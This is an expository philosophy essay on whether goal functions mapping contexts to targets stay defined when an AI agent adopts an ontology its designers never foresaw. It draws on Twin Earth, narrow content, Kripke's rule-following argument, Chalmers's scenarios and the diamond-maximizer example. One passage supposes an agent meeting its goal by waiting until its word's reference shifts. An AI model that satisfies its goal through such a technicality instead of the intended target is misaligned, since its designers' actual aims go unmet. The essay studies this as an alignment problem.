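# Whether context-dependent goals are defined in worlds their designers did not foresee

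## Goals as functions from environments to targets

A context-dependent goal is a goal whose object varies with the agent's environment. Such a goal can be written as a mathematical function, here called a *goal function*, that takes an environment (the *context*) as input and returns what the goal is about in that environment (the *target*). The idea comes from the philosophy of language and mind of the 1970s and 1980s, which used it to explain how two people with identical inner lives could be thinking about different substances. It also matters for the design of artificial agents, because an agent that learns may come to understand the world very differently from how its designers did when they wrote its goal. The function may not return a target in that case, and whether it does depends largely on what exactly it takes as input.

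### Twin Earth and two kinds of content

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Hilary Putnam (1975) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that resembles Earth in almost every respect, including having inhabitants who speak English. The liquid they call "water", however, is not H₂O but a compound with a long and complicated formula, which Putnam abbreviates as XYZ. XYZ tastes like water, quenches thirst, falls as rain and fills the lakes, and nobody can tell it from water at ordinary temperatures and pressures.

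Now go back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry of the local liquid. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart, Twin Oscar, who matches him in appearance, feelings, thoughts and interior monologue. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O in 1750, just as it did in 1950, and that Twin Oscar's word applied to XYZ. If so, a speaker's psychological state does not settle by itself what the speaker's words apply to. (Human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar could not quite be an exact duplicate. Putnam's other cases, such as one in which aluminium and molybdenum have changed places, avoid this wrinkle.)

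Putnam's reason is the way people introduce such words. Someone who points at a glass and says that this liquid is water means by "water" whatever is the same liquid as the stuff that people nearby have mostly been calling "water", rather than whatever looks and tastes like it. Finding out what that stuff is may take a lot of chemistry. The definition assumes that the glass holds that stuff. If it turns out to hold gin, the definition no longer applies and some fallback condition takes over. The definition also assumes that the watery stuff is all of one kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* includes two variants of the story in which it isn't. If some of it had been H₂O and the rest XYZ, "water" would have referred to anything that was either. If it had come in a huge number of microstructures, "water" would probably have referred to anything with the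 right observable properties.

Other people are also part of the environment. In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. But if everything inside him were the same and his community used "arthritis" for rheumatoid ailments in general, his belief would be about that wider class of ailments and could well be true.

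Philosophers call what a belief, desire or intention represents its *content*. *Wide content* depends partly on the thinker's environment. *Narrow content* depends only on the thinker's internal state, so any exact duplicate of the thinker must share it. When Oscar and Twin Oscar are thirsty, their desires differ in wide content, because Oscar wants H₂O and Twin Oscar wants XYZ. Yet both men walk to the well at the same moment and for what looks like the same reason, which is one of the main arguments that thoughts have narrow content too. Burge doubts that narrow content is of any use, while Gabriel Segal denies that the Twin Earth cases establish any wide content. The proposal discussed here takes the middle position that many thoughts have both.

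### Narrow content as a function

Oscar and Twin Oscar are thinking about different things, but they share something that yields thoughts about H₂O on Earth and thoughts about XYZ on Twin Earth. Stephen White in 1982 and Jerry Fodor in 1987 proposed that what they share, narrow content, is a function from contexts to wide contents. This is known as the mapping view.

*Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011) quotes Fodor's reasoning about narrow content. Fodor argues that some relation between Twin Oscar and Twin Earth, which he calls condition C (for context), must make Twin Oscar's "water" thoughts about XYZ. Because the twins are neurologically identical, Oscar's thoughts would also be about XYZ if he were in Twin Oscar's context. On this view, two thoughts have the same narrow content only if they yield the same wide content in every context. Its critics include Stich, who says he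 is not at all clear about what a context is, but the view supplies the form that a context-dependent goal needs.

A context has to include the thinker's history as well as his present surroundings. Suppose a spaceship carries Oscar to Twin Earth overnight. He wakes, sees a lake of XYZ and thinks "water". Intuitively, his thought is still about H₂O, and he has misidentified the liquid in the lake. A function of his present surroundings alone would return XYZ as soon as he landed. If Oscar stays for years and never meets H₂O again, his thoughts seem gradually to become about XYZ, although he will notice no change. Both verdicts depend on how he acquired the concept and what he has interacted with since.

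White kept the two ingredients apart. His function takes the context in which someone acquired a concept and returns a second function, which takes the context in which the thought occurs and returns a wide content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to fold the two stages into one. Let *c* be a context rich enough to include both the thinker's history and the thinker's present situation, and let *g* be White's function. Then *f*(*c*) = *g*(*c*)(*c*) is a single function of the kind Fodor had in mind. Writing *C* for the set of contexts and *T* for the set of targets, the general form is

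*f*: *C* → *T*

and for "water" the two familiar rows are these:

| Context *c* | Target *f*(*c*) |
|---|---|
| The thinker acquired "water" where H₂O fills the lakes | H₂O |
| The thinker acquired "water" where XYZ fills the lakes | XYZ |

Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth belongs in the top row.

Neither Oscar could have written this table, because in 1750 nobody had the term "H₂O" and the inhabitants of Twin Earth had no name for XYZ other than "water". If Putnam is right, each man's word still had a definite target, fixed by the actual chemistry of the lakes around him. A person can evidently have such a function in his head without being able to list its inputs and outputs. A designer who wants to build the function into a machine faces a difficulty that Oscar did not, since the machine will do only what some explicit procedure or training process makes it do.

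### A goal for a designed agent

Philosophers have already applied the Twin Earth argument to AI systems. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if the content of thoughts depends on the environment, nobody can determine a system's beliefs and desires from its internal computations alone; the interpreter also needs to know what the system has been in causal contact with. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), agree that internal computational states do not fix content, but they caution that existing accounts of which environmental factors matter are accounts of human beings, and that an AI system's connections to its surroundings and to a community are very different. One cannot assume that the kind of history that fixes the meaning of Oscar's word also fixes the meaning of a machine's.

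Burge and Segal disagree about what human thoughts are like, which an interpreter has to discover. Whichever of them is right, someone building an agent can stipulate that its goal should work as "water" does on the mapping view.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an AI alignment wiki, gives the usual example: an agent with unlimited computing power whose goal is to turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond. The example uses diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics. The agent's model of the world represents each atom as a token with a type number, 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it bonds with. The designers write a goal that counts the 6-tokens whose lists contain exactly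 four other 6-tokens. The agent then runs experiments and finds evidence of nuclei.

Arbital distinguishes two problems for designers in this position. In the "unknown substrate" problem, they do not know what diamond ultimately consists of. A carbon atom turns out to have a nucleus with six protons, protons turn out to consist of quarks, and something else may lie beneath quarks. In the "unknown representation" problem, they know what diamond is but not where to find it in the agent's model, which the agent has learned for itself and stores in its own format. According to Arbital, the second problem will probably arise much earlier in practice, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

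Suppose the designers had permanently fixed one target, diamond made of the indivisible carbon atoms of their own physics, and had let the agent consider only universes built from such atoms. Our universe is not built from them. According to Arbital, the simplest hypothesis left to the agent would be that it lives in a universe where everything is made of classical atoms, including an enormous computer that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. We can't say what it would actually do, but there is no reason to expect much diamond in our universe.

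This is the main reason to specify a target for each environment rather than a single fixed one. The designers cannot be sure what their universe is fundamentally made of, and they did not want the goal to depend on their physics being final. They cared about the hard, clear stuff in the ground, whatever it turned out to be, much as Oscar cared about the stuff in the lake. In a universe of indivisible atoms, a goal function can return structures of such atoms, and in a universe of nuclei and electrons, it can return structures of six-proton nuclei that share electrons in the right pattern.

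Filling in the second row takes some judgment, which the first row did not. Carbon-14 forms the same kind of chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Designers without the concept of a neutron had no reason to decide whether carbon-14 counts.

### The domain problem

An *ontology* is the set of objects, states and properties an agent uses to model the world. The designers' ontology above contained atoms and bonds, and the agent's later one contains nuclei and electrons. The *domain* of a function is the set of inputs for which it has a value. A function is *total* over a set if it has a value for every member, and *partial* if it has no value for some members. For example, 1/*x* is total over the positive real numbers but partial over all real numbers, because it has no value at zero. A claim that a goal function is total must therefore specify the set of contexts. A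 goal function that covers every arrangement of classical atoms is total over classical universes but may still be partial over the ways our universe could turn out to be.

A function that is undefined in an environment is different from one that returns an empty target there. Eighteenth-century chemists had a concept of phlogiston, but no such substance exists. A function that returns "nothing" for phlogiston in our world is still defined there. If it were undefined, an agent relying on it would have no instruction, not even to stop looking.

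A programmer can also easily make a partial function total by adding a default, so that any context not on the list scores zero diamonds whatever happens in it. But according to Arbital, an agent whose goal gives the same constant score to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like an agent that assigns such universes no probability. It ignores the effects of its actions in those universes and acts on whatever small chance remains that it lives somewhere else. The designers still need a value that reflects what they meant by diamond.

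The domain problem is that a goal function needs an input, and its designers had no words for the input it will receive. Designers around 1900 could have written a row for every arrangement of atoms they could conceive of and still have had no row beginning "if the world consists of quantum fields", because they did not have the concept of a quantum field. An *unforeseen ontology* is one whose basic terms the designers neither had nor could have listed. Until the function has an input, we cannot ask whether it returns the right target. Chalmers touches on this problem when he remarks that it is not obvious in advance how to specify the environmental states that an interpreter of AI systems should take as input. De Blanc (2011) raises the same problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, warning that an agent's original goal "may not be well-defined" once the agent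 replaces its ontology.

Philosophers and AI researchers have come up with several things that might serve as inputs, or that might turn an unfamiliar input into a familiar one:

- Designers could describe every *scenario*, meaning every maximally specific way the world might turn out to be for all one can tell by reasoning alone, using only expressions whose reference would be the same for a speaker and for a duplicate in another environment.
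- They could supply a limited class of truths about the world, a *scrutability base*, from which an ideal reasoner could work out all the others, including the truth about what the target is.
- They could state the goal in terms of percepts or computations, on the thought that these stay available to the agent however its model of the world changes.
- They could use de Blanc's *state map*, a matrix that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and apply the original goal to the result.
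- They could attach the goal to *latent variables*, the quantities a model uses to explain observations without observing them directly, and look for conditions under which any other good model must contain a counterpart.

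## What the function takes as input: worlds or descriptions of worlds

The phrase "a function from contexts to targets" can mean two things. A *world function* pairs an environment itself, including its lakes and chemistry, with a target. A *description function* takes a text, a data structure or a set of equations that describes an environment. Putnam's argument concerns a world function, since the liquid itself, rather than anyone's description of it, gave Oscar's word its reference. A computer can only work with a description function, because its input must be encoded as data.

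As before, let *f*: *C* → *T* take contexts to targets. Let *D* be the set of descriptions that some language allows, and let *d* take each context to its description, if it has one. A description function is then *h*: *D* → *T*, and its designers hope that

*h*(*d*(*c*)) = *f*(*c*)

for every context *c* in which the agent might find itself. Someone who claims that a goal is defined in strange worlds could be talking about either side of this equation. The claim is much easier to establish for the right-hand side.

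### Total functions are easy to come by

Mathematicians usually treat a function as a set of ordered pairs in which each input appears exactly once. If a goal function has gaps, we can make it total over *C* by pairing each missing context with any target we like. This works even for worlds made of things no human will ever think of, because the set of pairs exists whether or not anyone can write it down.

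A small example shows why this is no use to a designer. Suppose physics could turn out in ten ways, and in each of them "diamond" could sensibly mean either a narrow class of material (one isotope of carbon, say) or a broad one (every isotope). The designers have thought about four of the ten and chosen a target for each. The other six have two possible targets each, so 2⁶ = 64 total functions agree with everything the designers decided. In each of those six contexts, 32 of the functions return the narrow class and 32 return the broad one. All 64 functions exist, so their existence gives us no reason to prefer any of them. If "nothing" is also a possible value, there are 3⁶ = 729 such functions.

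The designers need something that picks out one of the 64, such as an intention they had, a procedure they wrote down, or a fact about the world that favours one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about narrow content. On the mapping view, any function from contexts to contents would formally qualify as a narrow content, even one that no mind could implement, so we are really interested in the algorithm rather than the bare function. With infinitely many possible descriptions and two targets, there are uncountably many total functions but only countably many computer programs, so almost all of the functions have no program that computes them.

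A program can return an output for every input even though the goal its designers wanted it to express is undefined for some of those inputs. For example, a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs may well return "cat" for a picture of static, but nobody would take that output to reflect what its designers meant by "cat".

### Languages that are easy to read and languages that cover everything

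Arbital's two problems concern different parts of the equation. If designers don't know what the world is made of (an unknown substrate), they are uncertain about *c*. If they can't find the target in the agent's model (an unknown representation), they are uncertain about how to read *d*(*c*), and they could have this problem even if they knew all of physics.

Arbital uses AIXI to illustrate the second problem. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its observations. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts the bits coming from, say, a webcam. These programs can describe any world that a computer could simulate, but there is no general rule for working out from a program how many diamonds are in the agent's surroundings. The program may contain a model of the world that is accurate down to the atom,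 but in a format that nobody knows how to read.

The program may also describe the world less directly. In one of Arbital's examples, it simulates a large universe, locates an advanced civilisation that has evolved there, and induces that civilisation to predict the webcam's output. To get a diamond count from this description, one would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, read its thoughts, and hope that it had already worked out how much diamond was near the webcam.

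The agent that considers only universes of classical atoms has the opposite problem. Anyone can find the diamonds in its descriptions by counting tokens, but none of those descriptions directly represents our universe. Designers therefore need a language broad enough to include the actual world but narrow enough that they can find the target in any description, and a language that meets one requirement may fail the other.

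### Four ways to fail

A goal function can go wrong in a given context in at least four ways:

1. The context has no description. The designers' language has words for atoms and bonds, the world consists of quantum fields, and nothing one can say in the language describes that world well enough to serve as an input.
2. Two contexts share one description although they call for different targets. In the vocabulary of 1750, Earth and Twin Earth are both planets with a clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes.
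3. The context has a description but there is no verdict, because nothing settles which target the goal has there. Carbon-14 may be such a case for designers who had never thought about neutrons.
4. There is a verdict, but nothing in the world answers to it, as with phlogiston.

The function *h* returns one target for each description, so if two contexts share a description but need different targets, *h* must be wrong about at least one of them, however it is written. The designers then need a richer language, and even a complete objective description of the world may not be enough. *The Components of Content* (Chalmers 2002) considers a world that contains both an H₂O planet and an XYZ planet. Someone who knew every objective fact about that world still could not tell whether "water" referred to H₂O or XYZ without knowing which planet he was on. Chalmers therefore uses *centred worlds*,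 which are worlds with a particular individual and time marked. One context can also have several descriptions, which is harmless as long as *h* returns the same target for all of them. For example, a realistic agent would describe an aeroplane wing as a shape when it did aerodynamics and as atoms when it did chemistry.

A missing verdict is different because further detail may not help. Chalmers allows that a complete specification of a world may fail to settle whether someone there is tall. Giving the person's height to ten more decimal places would not settle it, because the concept of tallness is vague.

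The phlogiston case belongs on the list because a designer would probably be unhappy with it, but the function is still defined there, since "nothing" is a value. Suppose an agent that wants phlogiston thinks there is a 90% chance that it doesn't exist and a 10% chance that it does and that a certain plan would yield 50 grams. The plan's expected yield is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 50 = 5 grams, which the agent can compare with the yield of other plans. If the zero were undefined, the sum would be undefined too, and the agent couldn't make the comparison. A function that is undefined in one context the agent considers possible can therefore spoil its decisions even if the actual context is ordinary.

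When it isn't obvious whether a case involves an empty target or a missing verdict, one test is whether claims about the target are false or neither true nor false. "This jar contains phlogiston" is false, so phlogiston is an empty target. In a case of Stalnaker's that Chalmers discusses, Bert relies on other people for the meaning of "arthritis" and thinks that his father has arthritis in his thigh. Chalmers says that in a world where Bert's language has no such word, Bert's concept picks out nothing, which resembles the phlogiston case. But he adds that the thought has no truth-value there, because someone who borrows a concept from a community presupposes that the community has it, much as a speaker who mentions the present king of France presupposes that there is one. By this test, the case involves a missing verdict.

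### What to hold constant

Whether a function is total depends on which contexts it is meant to cover. On the mapping view, a context is an environment in which the thought occurs, so Oscar's "water" function takes only environments that contain his "water" concept or some counterpart of it. We then need to know what makes something a counterpart. Ned Block asked Fodor in 1991 what we hold constant when we imagine the same thought in a different environment, and Block and Stalnaker returned to the question in 1999.

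If thoughts are something like sentences in the head, as Fodor supposes, we have to choose what to hold constant across worlds. If we hold only the inner symbols constant, we include worlds where they mean something unrelated. Chalmers gives Block's objection that in some worlds Oscar's symbol for water refers to steel. In some worlds with nothing watery in them, the inner sentence that means "water is wet" on Earth means that dogs have fur, and is true because the dogs there are furry. If we hold the wide content constant, the function returns H₂O everywhere and no longer depends on the context. If we hold the narrow content constant, we get the right worlds, but the definition is circular because narrow content is what we were trying to define.

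White avoided the steel problem by requiring a functional duplicate of the whole thinker. Block objected that two people with any functional difference could then never share a narrow content, and that learning anything would change all of a person's narrow contents.

An agent's designers have much the same options. If only a variable's name has to stay the same, the variable can track something quite different in another agent's memory. If its referent has to stay the same, we are back to the agent that cares only about classical carbon. And if the agent's entire internal state has to stay the same, an agent that has just discovered nuclei falls outside the domain of the goal it had the day before. But designers, unlike Block and Stalnaker's opponents, can stipulate an answer. They might take the domain to be every environment in which this program, starting from this state, could run. That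 would determine which contexts to include, but not what the target is in any of them.

### Diagonal propositions

One version of the mapping view gives narrow contents truth conditions of their own. Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks that it contains water. The table follows an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Each row is a context Oscar might be in, and each column is a world in which we can evaluate the thought he would have in that context.

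| Context | World 1: XYZ in the beaker | World 2: H₂O in the beaker | World 3: sulphuric acid in the beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oscar acquired "water" from XYZ; the beaker holds XYZ | true | false | false |
| 2. Oscar acquired "water" from H₂O; the beaker holds H₂O | false | true | false |
| 3. Oscar acquired "water" from H₂O; the beaker holds sulphuric acid | false | true | false |

A row gives the wide content of Oscar's thought in one context. The *diagonal proposition* consists of each context's entry for its own world, and here those entries are true, true and false. Oscar doesn't know chemistry, so he cannot tell which row he is in, but he grasps the diagonal. He knows his thought is true if the stuff in the beaker is the stuff from which he got the word.

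Stalnaker invented the device in the 1970s for a different purpose. He recalls in *Assertion Revisited* that he wanted to explain how "Hesperus is Phosphorus" can be informative. Both names refer to Venus, so on the theory of names he accepts, the sentence could not be false. Yet a hearer who thinks the evening star and the morning star are two bodies learns something from it, and the diagonal proposition is a good candidate for what the hearer learns.

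For a goal, the rows matter more than the diagonal. If Oscar wants the beaker to contain water, and we read "true" as "satisfied", his context selects a row, and that row sorts outcomes into those that satisfy his goal and those that don't. An agent that pursued the diagonal instead could satisfy its goal by filling the beaker with XYZ and waiting on Twin Earth until its word "water" came to refer to XYZ. Chalmers says in a note that a simple set of worlds cannot in general capture the content of a desire, because a desire can favour different worlds depending on which scenario is actual. One of his examples is "I want to be over there".

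Chalmers's main complaint is that a diagonal proposition has a truth-value only in worlds that contain the thought in question. The thought that someone is thinking ought to be false in a world without thinkers, but the diagonal approach leaves it undefined there. "I am a philosopher" ought to be true in any world centred on a philosopher, even one who is thinking about something else.

This complaint seems less serious for goal functions than for a theory of thought. Whenever an agent consults its goal, its context contains that goal, so it never needs a row for a context without it. The agent does need to evaluate outcomes in which it no longer exists, but those outcomes are columns, and a row can have as many columns as we like.

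Stalnaker accepts that the diagonal is well-defined only for a limited range of worlds. He uses it to represent what people in a conversation take for granted, which requires only that the thought or utterance have a recognisable counterpart in each world they are considering. If Daniels says "Empedocles leaped" and O'Leary thinks he is speaking German and saying "Empedocles liebt" (Empedocles loves), we can represent the misunderstanding without deciding whether the two utterances are strictly the same event. This is a sensible way to study conversation, but Stalnaker never meant it to guarantee a value in worlds that none of the speakers had considered.

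Chalmers takes Oscar's thought as it is here, rather than looking for it in other worlds, and asks what Oscar should conclude on the hypothesis that a given scenario is actual. For example, on the hypothesis that the liquid in the lakes is and always has been XYZ, Oscar should conclude that water is XYZ. This procedure doesn't require a counterpart of Oscar, so the question of what to hold constant does not arise. But a hypothesis has to be stated in some vocabulary, which is why Chalmers also requires a canonical description of each scenario. In effect, his function takes descriptions as input instead of worlds, and the difficulty is now in specifying the language of those descriptions.

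### Stalnaker's charge against Fodor

Stalnaker replied to Fodor's argument for the mapping view in a 1989 essay, *On what's in the head*. According to a course handout on the essay, *What's in the head* (2025), he objected that Fodor had said what narrow content should be, but not how to specify the mapping or how the thinker's internal state alone determines it. Twin Earth stories make specifying the mapping look easier than it is, because the storyteller just declares that Oscar and Twin Oscar share every intrinsic property. We cannot infer from this which properties those are or how they produce the mapping.

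Stalnaker compares the project to trying to define a footprint without mentioning what caused it. An ordinary footprint is a mark made by a foot. We could define a "narrow footprint" as any foot-shaped dent in the sand, whatever its origin. This works fairly well because human feet have roughly the same shape, but it still relies on a fact about feet that isn't in the sand. If we had started with the prints of any animal, including hooves and paws, the narrow definition would be a long list of alternative shapes and of little use to a theory.

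Suppose an agent's goal concerns diamonds. If the things that deserve the name "diamond" in different possible universes have much in common, the designer may be able to state what they share and let the agent apply it to a new universe. If they have little in common, the goal function is just a list of what counts as diamond in each universe, and it is undefined in any universe the designer did not list.

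Stalnaker also thinks that facts about each world, such as who has interacted with which liquid, determine what a thought is about there, and that the table of contexts and contents only records the results. If he is right, a designer cannot use the table to find out what a goal is about in a new context, because the designer would already have to know how reference works in that context to fill in the row.

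### Values at inputs nobody has considered

Even with a settled domain and a suitable language, we still have 64 functions that fit everything the designers decided. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that nothing could single out one of them. Suppose that you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and that someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

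*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both *x* and *y* are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. If you meant quus, the right answer is 5. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest you meant quus, but he asks which fact about you makes the suggestion false. In a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, he grants that you meant to apply the same function as before. But you had given yourself only a finite number of examples of that function, so he asks, "But who is to say what function this was?"

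The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your mind and behaviour that might be relevant, so the puzzle is not about missing evidence. If you still cannot find a fact that made addition the function you meant, she concludes that there isn't one. Saying that you learned a general rule for adding doesn't help, because the words of that rule also have only finitely many past uses, and the sceptic can reinterpret them in the same way. A designer who writes "in new cases, count whatever is relevantly similar to diamond" has the same problem, since "relevantly similar" must itself be applied to new cases.

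The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, points out that if you mean *horse* by "horse", there are infinitely many truths about where the word correctly applies, including truths about horses on Alpha Centauri. He also argues that the sceptic can attack the contents of thoughts in the same way as the meanings of words, so appealing to what the designers had in mind does not answer the sceptic.

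The most popular reply is that your dispositions fix what you mean. You had never computed 68 + 57, but you were disposed to answer 125. Kripke has three objections. First, some numbers are so large that you would die before you could take them in, so you have no disposition to give their sum. A version of quus that departs from addition only at those numbers therefore fits all your dispositions. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if dispositions fixed meaning, that answer would be correct for him. Third, meaning is supposed to determine what you should say, but a disposition determines only what you will say.

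Simon Blackburn has tried to defend the view by idealising the dispositions. A glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although no glass would survive the journey. In the same way, perhaps, you are disposed to give the sum of two enormous numbers, because you would do so if your ordinary dispositions could operate there. Boghossian replied in 2015 that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing its physical nature, but to imagine you adding those numbers we might have to give you a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain you could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that you have the potential to be world champion.

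For a goal function, the actual dispositions of designers in 1900 are of little use, because those designers would have been baffled if someone had asked them which excitations of a quantum field counted as diamond. Idealised dispositions look more promising than they do in arithmetic. People with ordinary brains did learn quantum mechanics, so we can sensibly ask what the designers would have said after a few years of study. Boghossian's objection therefore has less force here, at least for ontologies that humans could learn.

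The problem of error is harder to avoid. The designers might study the new physics and then misapply their own concept, so we have to consider only what they would say if they made no mistakes. But then we need to explain what counts as a mistake without already assuming the right answer. Two equally good teachers might also leave the designers with different views about carbon-14, and we can't use the idea of an idealised disposition to choose between the teachers.

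Another reply appeals to facts about the world instead of facts about the speaker. David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the natural ones. Stalnaker explains that Lewis needed some such restriction because properties are so plentiful that, without it, any theory can be interpreted as true in any world of the right size. Naturalness might well rule out quus. It would probably also rule out most of the sillier ways of extending "diamond", such as one that switches to granite in worlds with quarks. It is less clear that it would settle the carbon-14 case, since the element carbon and the isotope carbon-12 both seem to be perfectly natural kinds.

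Some philosophers no longer assume that the function must already have a value for an unforeseen context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson concludes from Kripke's argument that we settle what we mean by an expression only over time. On that view, an unforeseen context may have no target until people decide on one. Critics answer that the sceptic's challenge still applies to his view, presumably because the sceptic can ask what each later decision meant.

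Boghossian thinks that there are facts about meaning and that we cannot reduce them to facts of any other kind. This position is attractive because most of us feel certain that we meant addition. If it is correct, there may be a fact about what the designers' goal picks out among quantum fields, and *f* may have a value there. However, a programmer cannot write an irreducible fact about meaning into *h*.

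## A neutral vocabulary for describing any scenario

If a goal function takes descriptions as its input, its designers need a language that can describe every way the world might turn out to be, including those involving physics nobody has thought of yet. *The Nature of Epistemic Space* (Chalmers 2011) gives two ways to construct such descriptions. One starts from possible worlds and restricts the words we may use to describe them. The other starts from an imaginary language with the largest possible vocabulary.

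Both methods rely on an idealised notion of possibility. A claim is *epistemically possible* if no amount of reasoning alone could rule it out. It is epistemically possible that water is not H₂O, because chemists had to do experiments to find out that it is. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is not epistemically possible that the theorem is false, because reasoning alone can rule that out. A scenario *verifies* a sentence if the sentence is true on the assumption that the scenario is actual. Chalmers's main requirement, which he calls *Plenitude*, is that a sentence is epistemically possible if and only if some scenario verifies it. For a goal function, this means that anything an ideal reasoner could not rule out in advance is true in at least one input.

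### Why "water" must stay out of the description

When he builds scenarios out of possible worlds, Chalmers uses centred worlds, so that a description can include the fact that I am on this planet and not that one. The *canonical specification* of a centred world has the form

*D* and "I am φ₁" and "now is φ₂"

where *D* describes the whole world objectively, φ₁ is true only of the individual at the centre, and φ₂ is true only of the time at the centre. The scenario verifies a sentence if its canonical specification implies the sentence, meaning that an ideal reasoner could rule out the specification's being true and the sentence's being false.

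The choice of words in *D* matters. Suppose we describe Twin Earth with any sentence that is true of it. Since Saul Kripke's work on names, philosophers have usually held that "water", as we use it, refers to H₂O even when we talk about other possible worlds. On that view, "Water is H₂O" is true of Twin Earth too, since it means only that H₂O is H₂O. But if *D* includes that sentence, *D* implies it, and the scenario verifies it. The same happens with every other scenario, so no row of the table has "water" picking out XYZ, and the function returns H₂O everywhere.

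We can't keep the sentence out by including only sentences that Twin Earth verifies, because we have just defined verification in terms of the canonical specification. Chalmers avoids the circle by restricting *D* to *neutral* expressions, which intuitively behave in the same way whether we treat a scenario as actual or as a mere alternative to the actual world. He can't use that as a definition, because it would bring verification back in, so he offers an approximate test. An expression is neutral if nobody can construct a Twin Earth case for it, in which a competent speaker's duplicate means something different by the corresponding word. "Water" and "Hesperus" fail the test, while "and", "cause", "friend", "philosopher" and "consciousness" plausibly pass. "Hydrogen" and "oxygen" probably fail for the same reason as "water", so a neutral description would have to replace even the formula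 H₂O with an account of what the particles do and how they are arranged.

With a neutral description, we can say how a word gets its referent. We look for a predicate φ such that the specification implies that water, and nothing else, has φ. The referent of "water" in a given world is then whatever has φ there. This rule is the kind of goal function the designers wanted. For Oscar, φ might be something like being the liquid that fills the lakes and falls as rain around here. H₂O has that property on Earth and XYZ has it on Twin Earth, and Oscar doesn't need a name for either.

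A designer can apply the test for neutrality to existing words such as "cause" and "water", but not to the basic vocabulary of a physics that nobody has invented. The method assumes that every epistemically possible sentence follows from some epistemically possible sentence containing only neutral expressions and indexicals such as "I" and "now". This assumption would be false if the basic terms of an unforeseen ontology were all like "water" and there were no neutral way to say what they picked out.

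### A language with every possible word

Some philosophers think that every possible world has the same fundamental laws and properties as our universe. If they are right, a universe of indivisible carbon atoms is not a possible world, although no designer in 1900 could have ruled it out by reasoning. No centred world could then serve as the scenario, and Plenitude would fail. Chalmers rejects this view of laws, but he wants an account of scenarios that its defenders could accept, so he also constructs scenarios directly out of sentences.

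The sentences that describe scenarios belong to an ideal language *L*. They can be infinitely long, since the universe may be infinite. They contain only *invariant* expressions. An expression is invariant if competent speakers cannot differ in which truths involving it they could know by reasoning alone. Most names are not invariant. Someone who uses "Bill" and "William" interchangeably for a friend knows without investigation that Bill is William, but someone who learned the two names separately may have to find out. *L* contains a synonym for every possible simple invariant expression.

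A sentence *d* of *L* is *epistemically complete* if

1. *d* is epistemically possible, and
2. there is no sentence *s* of *L* for which *d* & *s* and *d* & ¬*s* are both epistemically possible.

In other words, *d* settles every question one can ask in *L*. A scenario is a class of complete sentences that all imply one another.

The vocabulary has to be so large because a smaller one can make an incomplete description seem complete. Suppose a language has only two basic sentences, *N* ("there are nuclei") and *Q* ("there are quarks"), and we can't infer either from the other by reasoning alone. *N* is not complete, because *N* & *Q* and *N* & ¬*Q* are both possible. The language has four scenarios, one for each combination of true and false. If we remove *Q*, *N* becomes complete, because it answers every question the language can still express. People who spoke only this smaller language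 would find no gaps in their descriptions, even though they would be grouping together universes that differ in what nuclei consist of. Designers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics are in a similar position.

For the ideal language, Plenitude requires that every epistemically possible sentence, in any language, follow from some complete sentence of *L*. Chalmers derives this from two theses:

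- (E1) Every epistemically possible sentence that anyone could utter follows from some epistemically possible sentence of *L*.
- (E2) Every epistemically possible sentence of *L* follows from some epistemically complete sentence of *L*.

The case for E1 is that *L* ought to be able to express any distinction that an ordinary speaker can draw. *L* has synonyms for the speaker's words if they are invariant, and if they are not, some invariant expression should still match what the speaker means on that occasion. The likely exceptions are words like "this" and "that". For example, someone whose visual field is perfectly symmetrical and seems to contain two red spots might think of one of them, "That spot is red." A full description of the world might include the fact that a red spot causes one of the experiences and a blue spot causes the other, but he still could not tell from it which experience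 is *this* one. Chalmers handles this by adding a term for the particular experience, which only that person can use at that time. A designer who specifies a goal by pointing at a sample might need a similar addition.

The argument for E2 is less direct. Suppose a sentence *s* of *L* is true. Vagueness aside, the world makes every sentence of *L* true or false, so a long enough conjunction of true basic sentences should be complete and should imply *s*. (It can't be the conjunction of all the true sentences, since it would then have to contain itself.) None of this depends on experience, so we know by reasoning alone that if *s* is true, it has a completion. Anyone who could show by reasoning alone that *s* has no completion could therefore show that *s* is false, which is impossible if *s* is epistemically possible. Facts about completions also seem to be knowable by reasoning if they are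 knowable at all. E2 can therefore fail only if some sentence lacks a completion and even an ideal reasoner could never find this out.

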